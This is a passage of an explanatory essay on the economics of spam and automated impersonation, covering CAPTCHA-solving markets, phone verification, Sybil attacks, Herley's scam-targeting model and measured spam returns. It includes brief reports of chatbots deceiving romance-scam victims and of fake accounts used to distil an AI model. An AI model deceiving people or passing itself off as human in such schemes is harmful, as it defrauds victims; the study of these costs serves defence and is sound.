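# The economics of automated spam and impersonation: why faking a person stays cheap and what raises the cost

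## What counts as proof that a user is human, and why do people fake it?

Spam is unwanted bulk messaging. Automated impersonation is the use of software to pass as a person, either an ordinary user or a specific individual. The two usually occur together because spammers and fraudsters work on services (email, social networks, shops, dating sites, paid surveys) whose rules are based on the assumption that a person is behind each account. The economic questions are how much it costs to fake that person, how much the fake earns, and whether anyone can make faking cost more than it earns.

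Free email providers make their money from advertising. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, described an "implicit compact" under which users are individuals who indirectly support the service by seeing ads. Because individuals also have limited time, and hardly anyone will write ten thousand emails in a day, the provider can offer everyone a generous mailbox. A program has no such limit and buys nothing from the advertisers. An operator with ten thousand accounts therefore takes up ten thousand users' share of the service while adding at most one person who sees the ads.

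*Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?* describes an early case at Yahoo. The company paid for free email and storage by selling advertising space, and spammers wrote programs that could rapidly open hundreds of accounts to send spam from. In 2009, the shutdown of a single big spammer cut the world's email traffic by a third, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012).

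False accounts are useful for more than sending messages. Many services count accounts, so each extra one works as an extra vote. A seller can post fifty good reviews of their own product from different accounts, and a musician can buy followers. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey of the research, lists inflating popularity, swaying public opinion and financial crime as uses of fake accounts. Paid surveys have the same weakness, because one person can answer as a hundred respondents and collect a hundred payments, leaving the researcher with a single person's guesses.

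Other services limit use by account, through free trials, usage caps and bans. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training material for their own models from more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy human customer might reach. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that whenever the company banned one of these accounts, a new one replaced it.

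Nobody knows how many fake accounts exist. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* reports that Facebook removed 1.3 billion in 2021, Instagram 95 million and Twitter 20 million, but these figures include only the accounts the companies caught. A large number may mean that detection is good, or that new accounts cost so little that attackers try again.

### Passing a check and deceiving a person

Faking a person can mean either passing an automated check or convincing another person. To pass the check, the attacker has to give the site a sign that someone is there, and it matters little who. To convince a person, the attacker has to make them believe that a human is writing, or that a particular human is, such as a daughter, an employer or a bank clerk.

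Yahoo had to deal with both programs that opened accounts and programs that talked with people in its chat rooms to sell things or gather personal information.

The distinction between passing a check and deceiving a person in conversation matters because the two have different costs. A check is much the same for everyone, so one business can sell a way of passing it to thousands of customers. A conversation has to suit the person being deceived and may go on for weeks. A defence against one also does little to stop the other. A fraudster who hires people to type messages can pass a test for humans because those people are human, and a persuasive chatbot still needs an account to write from. Chatbots can now be that persuasive. *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (Gaetano, 2026) reports on a study of romance scams in which bots persuaded people to install a suspicious app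 more often than human operators did.

A romance scammer on a social network has to pass as a person to the platform and as one particular person to the victim. Suppose the scammer invents a widowed engineer working abroad. The engineer needs an account, and most social platforms require a phone number at registration, as *Victim as a Service* (2025) notes in describing software that poses as a victim to study scammers. Any person with a phone would satisfy the platform at this stage. The scammer then has to keep the engineer believable through weeks of messages, until the victim sends money. If the platform closes the account before then, the scammer loses the conversation too. The money has to cover the cost of all the accounts and conversations, including those that came to nothing.

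### The basic checks

A request to a web server does not show who or what sent it. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early June 2026 programs made 57.4% of the requests for web pages on the network of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Some of these programs, such as search engine crawlers, do not pretend to be human. To find the ones that do, a site looks for proof of human presence, meaning any signal it accepts as evidence that a person is acting, though the common signals are all indirect.

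Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University coined the name **CAPTCHA** in 2000 as an abbreviation of "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Motoyama and colleagues give the usual definition, which is a test that is easy for people to solve, and easy for computers to generate and grade but not to solve. The classic form is a picture of distorted letters. Rijo calls the premise economic, since the task was meant to take a human little effort and software a lot of resources. Many newer versions show no puzzle and compute a score in the background from signals such as cursor movement, typing rhythm and browser characteristics.

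The last part of the definition depends on the state of the art, and *COGNITION* (2025) found that AI models now solve many picture-recognition CAPTCHAs cheaply and reliably. Designers can make the tests only so hard, because real users have to pass them. Social networks also give CAPTCHAs and phone checks to accounts that their software already suspects, because the software flags many real people by mistake and they need a way back in (*Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems*).

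In **SMS verification**, a site texts the user a code, and the user types it in. The texts are supposed to tie each account to a genuine phone, according to a Jerusalem Post report on the trade in such codes. Phone numbers cost money, and *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014) treats that cost as the purpose of the check. The check also assumes that each number belongs to one person, which isn't true of the numbers studied in *Your Code is 0000* (2023). Those numbers are shared and disposable, and public websites display the texts they receive. Some people use them for privacy and others for fraud.

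A site uses an **identity check** to find out which person it is dealing with. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the American standards agency NIST, calls this identity proofing and defines it as establishing a relationship between someone using an online service and a real-life person. The checker establishes that the claimed identity corresponds to a single individual, that the evidence (a passport, say) is genuine, and that the applicant is its rightful owner. Banks and government offices have reason to go to this trouble, but a support forum for people with a stigmatised illness could hardly ask for passports. The personhood credential, which would show that its holder is a real person without revealing who, is meant for such cases.

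**Account reputation.** An account's age, past behaviour and ratings from others also count as evidence. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) explains why with a game in which strangers meet in pairs and each can cooperate or cheat. If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate, because players punish whoever cheated last time, but if a new name is free, a cheat can return as a newcomer. The remedy is to treat all newcomers badly for a while, including honest ones, so that cheats have less to gain by starting over. The paper proves that once a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation than this one.

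An account takes time to build a reputation, but *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) acknowledges that a determined adversary can buy accounts that are years old and have a believable history. It also notes that the "verified" mark on Twitter, now X, became weaker evidence after the company began selling it in late 2022.

### Why nobody can guarantee separate identities

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many separate users. The term comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which is about computer networks with no one in charge. Such a network might keep three copies of a file on three machines for safety, but if the three machines are really one machine under three names, the extra copies add no protection. Douceur showed that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, a participant who sees only messages cannot in general tell whether the machines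 are separate.

Such a participant could test newcomers directly by setting each of them a computational puzzle that uses up most of a machine's capacity. But the weakest honest machine has to be able to pass, so an attacker with a machine a hundred times as powerful can pass a hundred times over and present a hundred identities. Everyone must also take the test at the same time, or one machine can pass under one name after another without limit.

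The participant could instead accept newcomers for whom existing members vouch. If 50 vouchers are enough, attackers who obtain 50 identities can then admit as many more as they like. Even a single weak attacker can gain several identities if honest members test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can present a different name to each of 20 groups of 50, and each group will vouch for the name it tested, leaving the attacker with 20 accepted identities.

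A guarantee would require that all participants have nearly equal resources, that the whole system tests everyone at once, and that vouchers outnumber failures in the system. Douceur concluded that no large system can meet these conditions.

False identities still require resources under this result, since an attacker in the direct test needs the resources of a hundred weak machines to pass as a hundred. The result also doesn't show that a trusted authority is sufficient. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method by which an authority could ensure that each entity has only one identity.

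The proof does not apply exactly to a website, because a website has someone in charge. But the operator still sees only messages and has to rely on someone else's knowledge of people. Douceur warned that designers often rely on an authority without noticing. For instance, a network that tells machines apart by internet address depends on whoever assigns the addresses, and an unrelated change in how they are assigned can undo the protection. SMS verification seems to depend on telephone companies in much the same way, and disposable numbers look like that kind of change.

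### Fixed and marginal cost

If false identities are always possible, what remains is their price, and here it matters how often the attacker has to pay. A fixed cost is one that stays the same however much one does, like the price of a printing press. A marginal cost is the cost of doing one more, like the paper and ink for one more leaflet. For an attacker these are the set-up cost, paid once, and the per-attempt cost, paid again every time. With set-up cost F, per-attempt cost v and n attempts, the average attempt costs

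F/n + v

Suppose the set-up cost, F, is $1,000 and each attempt costs a further one cent, v (both figures are invented). A thousand attempts then cost $1.01 each. A million cost about 1.1 cents each, of which the set-up accounts for only a tenth of a cent.

CAPTCHAs can be solved by software or by hired workers. Software takes skilled work to write but then costs almost nothing per puzzle, while workers need little preparation but must be paid for every puzzle. Motoyama and colleagues observed that software recovers its development cost only if it keeps working long enough, and that sites could shorten its useful life by changing the puzzle.

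*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), which proposes a test for AI agents rather than people, describes a visitor who uses an AI model to pass once and then lets a simple script do the rest. This spreads the cost of the model over everything the script does. Checking more often would stop that, but it would also inconvenience every legitimate visitor.

An attacker can also spread a cost over several identities. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) examines this using phone numbers, since one number can often verify several accounts. Suppose a number costs K and can verify up to m accounts, and each account has a further cost c. Then g accounts cost g(K + c) if each has its own number, but K⌈g/m⌉ + gc if they share numbers, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If a number costs 10 and verifies five accounts, and the further cost is 1 per account, a hundred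 accounts cost 300, where the site's designers may have counted on 1,100. If the further cost is 100 per account, sharing only reduces the total from 11,000 to 10,200. A check that looks expensive may therefore be cheap for someone who buys in bulk, depending on which part of the cost can be shared.

All this suggests that people will keep imitating humans for as long as the imitation costs less than it brings in. Motoyama and colleagues compared the market price of solving a CAPTCHA with the value of what the CAPTCHA protects. They argued that the existence of businesses selling solutions shows that an account is worth more to some attackers than the solving costs. The return need not be large. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers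 alone almost $20 billion.

If the amount of abuse depends on whether it is profitable, a defender only needs to raise the cost of an attempt above the break-even cost, which is the most an attacker can spend on it without losing money on average. A perfect test for humans isn't necessary. It would be evidence against this claim if abuse continued at the same volume after attempts had begun to lose money. That is easiest to imagine when the attacker is funded by a government and wants something other than money, such as an election result.

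## When does an automated attack pay for itself?

Most attempts at spam or fraud earn nothing, so the few that succeed have to cover the cost of the rest. If one person in a hundred would hand a scammer $10, an attempt on a random person brings in ten cents on average, so the scammer breaks even when each attempt costs ten cents. A scammer who can tell likely victims from unlikely ones can afford to spend more on each likely victim. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley built a model on this reasoning that accounts for both selective fraudsters and spammers who write to everybody.

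### Herley's model

Take a population of N users, of whom M are viable, meaning that an attack on them would yield money. The victim density, d, is M/N. Each attack costs C. An attack on a viable user leaves the attacker with a net gain of G after that cost, and an attack on anyone else loses C. The expected return from attacking everybody is

N × [dG − (1 − d)C]

which is positive when dG is greater than (1 − d)C. Collecting the terms in d gives

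d > C/(G + C)

G + C is the amount taken from a victim before subtracting the cost of the attack. As in the ten-cent calculation, the density of viable users times this amount must exceed the cost of an attack. If 1% of users are viable, the net gain from each must be more than 99 times that cost. Wealth alone doesn't make someone viable. A thief who steals a rich man's banking password gains nothing from the attack if he can't move the money irreversibly out of the account.

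When attacking everyone would lose money, attacking some people may still pay. An attacker can often see hints about who is viable, such as where people live, what they do for a living, or whether they have fallen for a similar scam before. Herley supposes that the attacker combines the hints into a score and attacks everyone above some threshold. Viable people tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap, so a lower threshold takes in more of the viable people and also more of the others. If the attacker reaches a share t of the viable people and a share f of the others, the return is

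N × [dtG − (1 − d)fC]

The attacker should keep lowering the threshold as long as the next group of people brings in more than it costs to attack. That group is worth attacking only if its share of all the viable people is at least

((1 − d)/d) × (C/G)

times its share of all the others. The higher this number, the choosier the attacker has to be.

In Herley's example, an attacker shown one viable and one non-viable person can tell which is which 90% of the time, and the net gain from a victim is nine times the cost of an attack. If one person in ten is viable, the number above is 9 × 1/9 = 1, and the attacker does best by attacking 81.8% of the viable people and 18.2% of the others. If one in a hundred is viable, the number rises to 99 × 1/9 = 11, and the best shares to attack fall to 34% and 1.3%. The table applies these shares to a population of 100,000, with a net gain of $9 per victim.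 In its last row, one person in a hundred is still viable, but an attack costs one-eleventh as much.

| Victim density | Cost of an attack | Viable people attacked | Others attacked | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1.00 | 8,180 | 16,380 | $57,240 |
| 1 in 100 | $1.00 | 340 | 1,290 | $1,770 |
| 1 in 100 | $0.09 | 818 | 18,020 | $5,720 |

Between the first row and the second, density falls tenfold, but the number of victims falls 24-fold and the profit 32-fold, because the attacker has fewer people to find and has to be more careful in looking for them. The effect gets stronger as victims get rarer. In one of Herley's cases, a fall in density from one in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number of victims about a thousandfold. Decoys also lower the density. In the simulations in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), a scammer starts losing money once more than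 half of their contacts are fake victims who will never pay.

The elevenfold fall in cost brings the number back to 99 × 1/99 = 1, so the attacker returns to the original operating point, attacking 81.8% of the viable people and 18.2% of the others. (If the victim's payment stays at $10, a tenfold fall is enough, because the attacker's net gain rises as the cost drops.) The number of victims rises from 340 to 818, but the number of people attacked for no gain rises from about 1,290 to about 18,000. Most of the extra attacks therefore reach people who would never have paid.

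### Why an absurd story can help

In an advance-fee scam, the victim pays to release a promised fortune. In a web collection of such emails, Herley found that 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country. Naming Nigeria looks like a poor choice, since by 2011 Google was already suggesting "Nigerian scam" to anyone who typed "Nigeria", and the scammers could presumably have named a country elsewhere.

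Herley argues that the first email costs almost nothing to send, but the replies are expensive to handle because the scammer has to answer each one, sometimes by telephone. That work earns nothing when people play along for a while and then back out. An absurd email puts most of these people off at the start. Those who still reply probably haven't heard of the scam, looked it up or asked a sensible friend.

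Suppose, for illustration, that a plausible scam email draws 1,000 replies, 12 of which lead to a payment of $1,500, while an absurd one draws 50 replies and 8 payments of the same size. If each conversation costs $20, the plausible email loses $2,000 and the absurd one makes $11,000. If each conversation costs $1, the plausible email makes $17,000 and the absurd one just under $12,000. The absurd email therefore earns more only when conversations are expensive. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) asks whether AI models can now do the work of carrying on these conversations.

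This is an inference from the model, since Herley had no scammers' accounts and did not compare the earnings of two wordings. Scammers who copied each other's emails would also produce many letters claiming to come from Nigeria. Still, the model explains why a wording that most readers laugh at could survive for years.

A selective attacker also needs a way to identify likely victims. Herley thought that a very accurate score might take hundreds of known victims to develop. Attackers most need such a score when victims are rare, but an attacker whose victims are one in 100,000 will struggle to find hundreds.

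### Measuring spam from inside a botnet

As the cost of each attack, C, approaches zero, an attacker has less reason to be selective, and the best policy is to attack everyone. In Herley's example, a spammer gains nothing by leaving out unlikely buyers because including them is free. A filter that blocks half the messages gives the spammer a reason to send twice as many.

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how few buyers can sustain a spam business. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers. Storm's central servers sent instructions through a middle layer of infected machines, called proxies, to the "workers" that sent the email. The researchers ran eight proxies of their own and altered the instructions passing through them so that links in the spam led to websites they had built. This added no spam, because the same people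 would otherwise have received the same messages with links to the real sites.

One of the researchers' websites was a close copy of an online pharmacy that Storm advertised. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but clicking "Checkout" produced an error page. Kanich and colleagues counted that click as a sale, although they couldn't know whether the visitor would have tried to pay or whether the card would have worked. They also had to exclude security companies' crawlers, which open links in spam automatically and made most of the requests to the site.

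Over 26 days in the spring of 2008, the workers on these proxies had 347,590,389 pharmacy messages to send. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of them. The site received 10,522 visits, or one for every 33,000 messages to be sent, and 28 people tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million. Their carts totaled $2,731.88, about $98 each, or $7.86 per million messages.

For comparison, Kanich and colleagues quote estimates that paper advertising cost at least $250 per thousand recipients and drew a response from about 2% of them. At that price, mailing 12.4 million people to find one buyer would cost $3.1 million, so paper advertisers have to consider whom they mail.

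Hiring someone else to send spam reportedly cost a little under $80 per million messages at the time, about ten times what the pharmacy messages brought in. Yet Storm kept sending them. Kanich and colleagues suspected that the botnet's operators were advertising the pharmacy for their own profit, partly because the pharmacy spam and the messages that spread Storm went to almost the same mix of addresses. If so, the operators' main expense would have been the labour of writing and maintaining the software, roughly the cost of "two or three good programmers".

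A customer who rents the botnet pays a per-attempt cost for every million messages, while its owner pays programmers a set-up cost that is the same whether the botnet sends a million messages or a hundred billion. Suppose three programmers cost $300,000 a year (an invented figure). The researchers' estimate of Storm's yearly sales implies about 445 billion messages a year. At that volume, the programmers add less than 70 cents to the cost of each million messages.

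The estimate of yearly revenue is much weaker than the count of 28 sales. Kanich and colleagues' proxies handled roughly 1.5% of the botnet, so the team scaled up the revenue they saw to $7,000 a day for the whole of Storm, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. If Storm had sent at the active rate all year, revenue would have been about $3.5 million. They called this "an admittedly dangerous assumption". The estimate rests on one campaign from one botnet in one month, and on very few purchases. If people buy at random, a count of 28 is compatible with a true average from about 19 to 40. The team also warned other researchers against applying the rate to other kinds of spam.

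Four years later, *PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) provided a partial check on Kanich and colleagues' guess that the sender's half of Storm's sales might be $1.75 million a year. It studied the leaked databases of three online pharmacy businesses, covering more than $185 million in sales. These businesses ran the websites and arranged for the drugs, and independent advertisers brought in customers for a commission, usually 30–40% of each sale. In almost three years of records, the operator of Storm and a second botnet, Waledac, received only $169,000 for directly advertising SpamIt, one of the three businesses. The operator could have earned more from other pharmacies or by renting out the botnets, so the records don't refute the estimate, but they suggest it is high.

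### What a cost attaches to

A spammer who makes about one $100 sale per 12.5 million messages takes in about $8 per million messages. If the spammer must send from accounts on a service, and passing the service's check, such as a CAPTCHA, costs $0.001, then whether the spam is still profitable depends on how many messages each check covers.

| One $0.001 check for every | Checks per million messages | Cost per million | Share of the $8 |
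|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 messages | 100 | $0.10 | about 1% |
| 1,000 messages | 1,000 | $1 | 12.5% |
| 125 messages | 8,000 | $8 | 100% |
| message | 1,000,000 | $1,000 | 12,500% |

The price of the check is the same in every row. If the service checks people only when they register and lets an account send 10,000 messages, the spammer will hardly notice. If the service closes accounts before they have sent 125, the same check takes everything the messages earn. In general, if a message brings in r on average and costs v to send, and an account costs K and sends n messages before it closes, the account pays for itself when

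n(r − v) > K

The account fee, K, is a set-up cost when one account sends many messages, but a per-attempt cost for someone who needs a new account every day. Closing accounts twice as fast hurts a spammer as much as doubling the price of the check. A higher price falls on every honest user, whereas faster closure affects only those whose accounts the service closes by mistake.

The $8 also overstates what most spammers would earn. At the commissions in the pharmacy records, the sender would keep $2.40 to $3.20 of it and would need to send roughly 310 to 420 messages from each account to recover a tenth of a cent.

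Real accounts have sometimes lasted no longer than that. Thomas, Grier and colleagues (2011), in *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect*, examined 1.1 million accounts that Twitter suspended over seven months. Together the accounts had sent 80 million spam messages, an average of about 73 each. At the pharmacy campaign's rate of return, 73 messages would earn $0.0006, less than even the hypothetical check would cost. But a tweet may well be worth more or less than an email, and a few accounts may have sent thousands of messages.

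Fraudsters who need time with each victim lose more when an account is closed. A romance scammer who takes $5,000 through one account could pay for five million such checks at a tenth of a cent each, so the price won't deter him, but losing the account in the third week of a conversation might. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026), a study of scam reports, found a similar difference in scammers' web addresses. Scams that impersonate authorities had the highest share of disposable addresses, while scams built on a relationship had the highest share of durable ones. The authority scams accounted for many of the reports and had fairly low median losses. These data include only scams that people noticed and reported, so the mix of reports may not match the mix of attempts.

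Advertised websites also need to stay online. Most visits to the copied pharmacy came within a day of the email, but a tenth came between a week and a month later. If someone closes such a site after two days, the spammer loses those late visitors but still pays the same amount to send the emails.

### Starting again under a new name

Closing an account does little if its owner can open another for free. Friedman and Resnick showed that communities where new names are free have to treat newcomers badly, and how badly can be estimated from their game. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2, which is 1 more than cooperating would bring, and the partner loses 1.

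Cheating and starting again is pointless only if being new also means losing about 1. In the arrangement that Friedman and Resnick analyse, established players cheat newcomers in about half of their meetings if people typically stay for many rounds. A cheated newcomer gets −1 instead of the 1 that cooperation would have brought, a loss of 2, so the expected loss is about 1. Honest people take this loss once, while cheats take it every time they restart. The condition resembles the one for spam accounts, where a new identity has to cost at least as much as its owner can gain by ruining the old one.

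If newcomers paid an entry fee, others could trust them from the start instead of treating them badly. But a fee that deters one person may be trivial to another. In Friedman and Resnick's example, players stay for ten rounds on average, so a lifetime of cooperation is worth about 10, and wealthy players mind a given fee only a hundredth as much as poor ones do. To offset what a wealthy player gains by cheating, the fee has to be around 100, which is ten times what the whole game is worth to a poor player. A fee that high keeps out honest people with little money, but a lower one lets rich cheats carry on. Friedman and Resnick proposed an identifier that each person can get only once in a given community, so that a cheat can't get a replacement at any price.

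### Expected punishment

Herley assumed that attackers on the internet run a negligible risk of arrest. Where the risk is real, it belongs among the costs. The economist Gary Becker set out how to count it in 1968; Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted 1974), supposes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending their time and resources in some other way. If the offence brings in Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is as bad as losing f dollars, the expected value is

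pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where U stands for how much the offender values a given sum. For someone indifferent to risk, this comes down to Y − pf. A 1% chance of losing $50,000 and a 5% chance of losing $10,000 both take $500 off the value of the offence.

Offenders who like or dislike risk respond differently to a higher chance of conviction than to a proportionally higher penalty. Becker noted a common view among judges that the higher chance deters more. In his model this is true only of offenders who like risk, and he cited early statistical work on seven American felonies that also suggested the chance of conviction matters more. If spammers like risk too, catching more of them would deter them more than threatening them with longer sentences.

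A conviction punishes the sender rather than each message, so the expected penalty per message falls as volume rises. Suppose a spammer faces a 1% chance each year of a penalty equivalent to $1 million. The expected cost is $10,000 a year. Spread over 10 billion messages, that adds $1 per million messages, an eighth of what a million messages earn in the round figures above. Spread over 100 billion, it adds ten cents per million. The threat of punishment therefore works as a set-up cost, and it adds the least per message for the largest senders unless the police are much more likely to catch them. That may well be the case, since the largest senders leave the most evidence.

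Becker's comparison of crime with other uses of one's time also applies to spam. Two people can face the same expected earnings from spam and the same risk of arrest, but only the one with poor lawful prospects will find it worth sending. The break-even cost therefore differs between attackers, and a defence that raises costs a little will drive out those with better alternatives.

### Attackers who misjudge their returns

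All these calculations assume that attackers know what they can expect to earn, but they mostly have to find out by trying. Herley describes an attacker who believes that one person in 1,000 is viable, that a victim yields 100 times the cost of an attack, and that he can pick out a viable person 99% of the time. The actual figures are one in 10,000, 20 times and 90%. None of these errors seems outlandish for a beginner, but together they make the result almost 7,000 times worse than he expected.

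If one attack in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker has a 37% chance of making 1,000 attempts without a single victim. At $20 an attempt, he has then lost $20,000 and can't tell whether to persist, because either bad luck or a bad plan could explain the loss. Attackers with small budgets have to stick to near-certain targets or risk running out of money before their first success, so a rise in costs probably hurts beginners before it hurts established operators.

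The leaked pharmacy records suggest that many beginners misjudged their prospects. McCoy and colleagues calculated that the median advertiser earned $292 a year in commission at GlavMed, $428 at RX-Promotion and $3,320 at SpamIt, which admitted advertisers by invitation. Five advertisers each made over $1 million in twelve months, but anyone who joined hoping to match them was very likely to be disappointed. The records don't show what the advertisers spent, and $292 may have been a decent return for a weekend's work.

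The pharmacies paid only for completed sales, so an advertiser who sent a billion messages and sold nothing cost them nothing, and they had no reason to warn advertisers who were losing money. Spam can continue at a loss to most of the people sending it, as long as newcomers replace those who give up. This is an exception to the simplest break-even argument, which says that abuse stops once attempts lose money on average. The exception is limited because the top tenth of advertisers brought in 75–90% of the revenue, and most of the money came from people who had been in the business longest and presumably knew what it paid. Making spam unprofitable for these advertisers would end most of the sales, though perhaps a smaller share of the messages.

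### Attackers who want something other than money

On 5 and 6 December 2011, after Russia's parliamentary election, 25,860 fake accounts spammed Twitter discussions where people were arguing about the result and organising protests. Thomas, Grier and Paxson (2012), in *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*, traced 440,793 tweets to these accounts, about 17 each. Many were gibberish or partisan jeers posted under the protesters' hashtags, so anyone searching for news of the protests had to sort through them. The accounts seem to have come from a commercial supplier, because they matched the naming patterns of some 975,000 others, most of which had never tweeted.

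As advertising, the attack would have lost money. At $8 per million messages, the two days of tweets would have earned about $3.50, while the accounts would have cost $26 even at a tenth of a cent each. Over the whole period that Thomas and colleagues examined, from May 2011 to January 2012, the accounts averaged about 95 tweets each, short of the 125 needed to cover that price. Twitter had suspended 24,203 of the accounts by the time of the study, but suspending them after the two-day attack could not undo it.

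Nobody has established who was behind the attack, or what drowning out the protesters was worth to them. G in Herley's formula could stand for the political benefit, but its value could be almost anything, so a defender can't work out the break-even cost. Political attackers still have budgets, though. With $1,000, an attacker can buy a million accounts at a tenth of a cent each, or 1,000 accounts at a dollar. Raising the price shrinks such an attack in proportion. It has no break-even price, but at a high enough price the budget buys too few accounts to drown anybody out. Twitter's search ranking also made each account less effective, because results sorted by relevance contained 53% fewer of the fake tweets.

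## What does it cost to buy human labour and verified accounts?

The spam calculations above use a real price from 2010, a tenth of a cent per check. The cheapest CAPTCHA-solving services then charged $1 per thousand solved CAPTCHAs and had people solve them. An attacker who needs a phone number can also pay to use one, usually for between a few cents and a few dollars. Many sellers advertise their prices openly, so researchers can track them over time.

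### Paying people to solve CAPTCHAs

A solving service connects attackers' software with workers who may be on another continent. The software sends a picture of a puzzle, a worker types the answer, and the service passes it back. Motoyama and colleagues found that this typically took 14 seconds. At one service they traced, customers paid $2 per thousand puzzles, of which workers received $1.

The team studied the market as both customers and workers. They sent each of eight services a puzzle every five minutes for about five months, and all but one got 86–89% of the answers right. As workers, they signed up to two job sites and recorded about 54,000 puzzles in 82 days. They didn't want to solve attackers' puzzles themselves, so they paid the same service to have its other workers answer each one.

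To find out where the workers lived, the team sent puzzles that read "Enter the current time" in 14 languages. Many workers copied the sentence, but 1,583 gave a recognisable time, and 78% of those times matched the time zone that includes China. Another test used number words in 21 languages, including Klingon, for which the most expensive service returned two correct answers.

Wages for solving CAPTCHAs fell quickly. Job advertisements offered as much as $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007, about $1 by mid-2009 and often $0.75 in 2010, when some workers were getting only $0.50. Anyone who can read letters off a screen can do the work, so recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam, where people would accept less. A worker who takes 12 seconds per puzzle solves 300 an hour and earns about 23 cents at $0.75 per thousand. According to figures published by one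 job site, the average monthly earnings of its top hundred workers fell from $106 at the start of December 2009 to $47 after the site cut its bonuses.

The owner of one solving service told the researchers that half his revenue was profit, so he could have cut his prices further. He had thousands of customers, but five to ten of them generated three-quarters of the traffic. As with the pharmacy advertisers, a defence that made the business unprofitable for a few large operators would remove most of the volume.

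### Why hired workers beat software

A program that solves CAPTCHAs saves its owner a worker's wage each time it succeeds. If it costs F to write, succeeds on a share a of its attempts and replaces workers who earn w per puzzle, it pays for itself after

F/(aw)

attempts. Motoyama and colleagues supposed that a new solver costs $10,000 and succeeds 30% of the time, which was the success rate of a real program they tested on an early version of the widely used reCAPTCHA puzzles. At $0.50 per thousand, $10,000 buys 20 million solutions from workers. The program would need over 65 million attempts to produce as many.

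The same formula shows how much the fall in wages hurt the case for software:

| Wage per thousand puzzles | When employers offered it | Attempts before the software pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 2007 | 3.3 million |
| $1.50 | mid-2008 | 22 million |
| $1.00 | mid-2009 | 33 million |
| $0.50 | 2010, lowest | 67 million |

The program also had to solve 20 million puzzles before the puzzle changed. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that the whole industry could solve around a million puzzles a day, and about a fifth of the puzzles they were given when they worked as solvers came from reCAPTCHA. If that share was typical, a program that took over all the reCAPTCHA work would have needed about three months to reach 20 million. The program they tested became public in mid-December 2009. By 24 January, reCAPTCHA had switched to a new version, and nobody had updated the program to solve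 it.

Quick changes favoured the defender because the site produced new CAPTCHAs and the attacker's software had to learn to recognise them. In most computer security contests the roles are reversed, and defenders have to recognise whatever attackers produce, such as a new virus. A popular solver is also easy to notice, since a program that fails 70% of the time lowers the share of correct answers across the whole site. Some well-run sites kept a replacement puzzle ready for when that happened. The owner of the solving service had tried software and given up, calling it "a big waste of time". The defender's advantage depended on each new puzzle needing new programming, so a general AI model that can make sense of an unfamiliar puzzle would remove it.

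New puzzles were less effective at stopping human solvers than at stopping software. In December 2009 Microsoft began using a puzzle in which visitors had to pick out the cats from pictures of cats and dogs. Five weeks later, a solving service was offering answers for $4 per thousand, twice its normal price. Its workers took a median of 39 seconds, compared with 17 for ordinary puzzles, and got 47% right.

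As far as Motoyama and colleagues could tell, the service did not double its workers' pay for these puzzles, but it raised the price to customers roughly in line with the time each puzzle took. A site could therefore make attackers pay more by making its puzzles longer, but its honest visitors would lose far more in time. The extra 22 seconds cost the attacker a fifth of a cent, while a visitor whose time is worth $10 an hour loses six cents' worth, about 30 times as much.

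### What attackers use the workers for

More than a decade later, the price of getting CAPTCHAs solved had hardly changed. *C-FRAME*, by Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues, found services charging $1 to $4 per thousand, although most large sites had by then replaced distorted letters with CAPTCHAs that track how a visitor behaves.

The newer CAPTCHAs made the trade easier to study. They depend on which site the visitor is on, so a solving service has to send its workers' software the address of the site under attack, whereas in 2010 workers received only a picture. Nguyen and colleagues built software that posed as workers at two services and recorded the addresses. In 92 days it logged 425,257 attacks on 1,417 sites, which the team traced to 58 countries.

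About 255,480 of the attacks, or 60%, targeted Twitter, mostly to create bot accounts. At $1 to $4 per thousand, solving all of those puzzles would have cost between $255 and $1,022. The team sorted the attacks into 34 categories, many of which have little to do with spam. Customers tried to buy tickets for a Taylor Swift concert in Brazil, file fraudulent claims in lawsuits, take appointments at a Spanish visa site in China, and download data from the government websites of 20 American states.

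Some of these prizes are worth far more than a spam account. A tout who expects to make $100 on a concert ticket could pay for 25,000 solved puzzles at the highest of these prices and still break even, so no plausible rise in wages would keep touts out. The figures count the puzzles that two services gave to simulated workers. They don't show how many attempts succeeded, and other services may well have different customers.

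### Accounts that come with a phone number

When a site also texts a code to new users, the attacker needs phone numbers as well as solved puzzles. Motoyama and colleagues reported, as an anecdote, that Gmail accounts typically sold for $8 per thousand until Google began asking some new users for a code, after which the accounts were hard to find at any price.

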